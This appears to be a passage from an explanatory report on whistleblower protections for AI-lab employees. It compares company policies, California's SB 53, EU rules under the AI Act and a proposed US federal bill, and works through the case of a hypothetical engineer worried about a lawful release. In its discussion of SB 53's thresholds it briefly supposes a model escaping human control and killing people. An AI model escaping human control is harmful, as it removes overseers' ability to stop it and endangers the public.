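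AIWI also compared what six companies have published about their whistleblowing policies. Only OpenAI had published its full policy, in October 2024, after the row over its agreements. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Mistral had disclosed little more than the existence of a policy. The comparison may be out of date for Anthropic, because Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reported in late 2025 that the company was about to publish its own. None of the six had published data on how well its system worked, such as how many reports it received or how many people left after making one.

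OpenAI has published its whistleblowing policy, but Transformer found it vague about specific protections and noted that reports go through the legal team, whose job is to defend the company. Other companies have been less open. AIWI's founder, Karl Koch, told Transformer that one of them, which he declined to name, had sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter over its campaign for companies to publish their policies.

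Employees may also doubt that they can stay anonymous. According to AIWI's summary of press reports, anonymous insiders said in February 2026 that OpenAI's security team had built a version of ChatGPT with access to staff messages, documents and email, and had used it to work out which employees had seen information that later appeared in the news. Companies have a legitimate interest in finding leaks, but the same tool could probably help identify the author of an anonymous complaint.

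### What the law protects

Employees who don't trust their company can go to the authorities instead. Whether the company may punish them for it depends mainly on where they work and what they report. These are the main rules written for AI or extended to it, including one that is still only a proposal:

| | California's SB 53 | EU whistleblower rules, as applied to the AI Act | US AI Whistleblower Protection Act |
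|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force since January 2026 | In force for the AI Act since August 2026 | Introduced in May 2025, apparently not passed |
| Whom it protects | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | Current and former workers, contractors, job applicants and some others | Current and former employees and contractors |
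| What they may report | A specific and substantial danger from a "catastrophic risk", or a breach of SB 53 | Breaches of the AI Act | Breaches of federal law involving AI, security flaws that could let someone steal advanced AI, or failure to deal with a substantial and specific danger |
| To whom | California's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague able to investigate | The employer or a public authority, and the public in limited circumstances | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, a manager, or a colleague able to act |
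| Remedy | Damages, a court order against retaliation, and legal fees | Compensation and court orders under national law | Reinstatement, double back pay, damages and legal fees |

SB 53 protects fewer people than its supporters first intended. Early drafts also covered contractors, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. Under the final version, only the safety-related group in the table is protected when reporting a danger that breaks no law. LawAI thinks the wording could cover anyone who works on information security, or only a few members of the safety team, and that a court may have to decide. California's older labour law protects other employees if they report a violation of the law, including a violation of SB 53.

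The law applies only to developers that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. In January 2026, LawAI knew of only two, OpenAI and xAI, though others may have passed the threshold since. The state can fine a company up to $10,000 for retaliating against a whistleblower. For developers large enough to face the law's strictest duties, that is at most 0.002% of annual revenue. A lawsuit by the employee could cost the company far more. If she shows that her report probably contributed to her dismissal, the company has to prove that it would have dismissed her anyway.

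The EU's rules cover more people than the other two and are the only ones that ever protect workers who go public, for example if the authorities fail to act in time or the public is in imminent danger. In November 2025 the EU launched a secure online tool for reporting breaches of the AI Act. An engineer in San Francisco could presumably use it, but she would struggle to sue an American employer under the laws of an EU country.

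The federal bill, the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, would fill many of the gaps in California's law. Its protections do not depend on a minimum number of deaths, and employees could not waive them or be required to take disputes to private arbitration first. LegisLetter's *S. 1792* shows that the bill was still in committee in June 2026. That month its two lead sponsors tried to add nearly identical protections to the annual defence bill, but there is no sign that Congress had passed either version by early December.

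Employees may also be able to report their company to the US securities regulator if it has misled investors about safety. The regulator pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the money it collects when the penalties exceed $1 million, according to Debevoise's *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026). Anthropic's staff may find this more useful now that the company has sold shares to the public. But the regulator awarded whistleblowers only $60 million in its 2025 financial year, far less than in earlier years.

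### A lawful release that an employee thinks is too dangerous

Suppose Mira, the hypothetical engineer who wanted three more months of testing, works in San Francisco. Her lab is about to release a new model that she still believes has a 2% chance of causing a serious accident. The lab has followed its published safety plan and told the truth about its tests.

California's older law doesn't protect Mira if she tells the attorney general, because she has no violation to report. SB 53 might protect her, but only if her job includes managing the risk of critical safety incidents. An ordinary engineer on the team that trains the model could see the same danger and have no protection.

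Even if Mira has the right job, SB 53 covers only some kinds of danger. A single incident must be capable of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. It must also involve the model helping to make a weapon of mass destruction, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping human control. Mira's report wouldn't qualify if she feared that the model would give bad medical advice and kill 1,000 patients in different hospitals, but it might if she feared that the model would escape control and kill 1,000 people at once. A court would still have to decide whether a 2% chance of that is a "specific and substantial danger".

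The federal bill fits her case much better. It would protect any employee who reasonably believed the company had failed to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger, even if the release was legal. Mira and the company would probably still argue about whether 2% is substantial and whether the existing safeguards are an appropriate response.

An employee's protection also depends on where she works. New York protects employees who report a substantial danger to public health or safety, even if no law has been broken. British law also protects workers who report a danger if they reasonably believe that someone's health or safety is likely to be at risk and that reporting it is in the public interest. A Google DeepMind engineer in London may therefore be safer reporting a dangerous but lawful release than an OpenAI engineer in San Francisco.

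Protecting Mira from dismissal would not stop the release. LawAI notes that California's attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when nobody has broken the law, and that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over such risks. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), three bills before Congress would create a regulator with the power to block dangerous models. If one of them passed together with the whistleblower bill, Mira could safely report the danger to someone able to act on it.

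For now, none of these American laws clearly protects her if she takes her warning to a journalist. She could resign and publicly explain why, as Coxon did, as long as she kept the lab's secrets. But she would lose her unvested shares, and the laws against retaliation probably wouldn't help her recover them, because she chose to leave.
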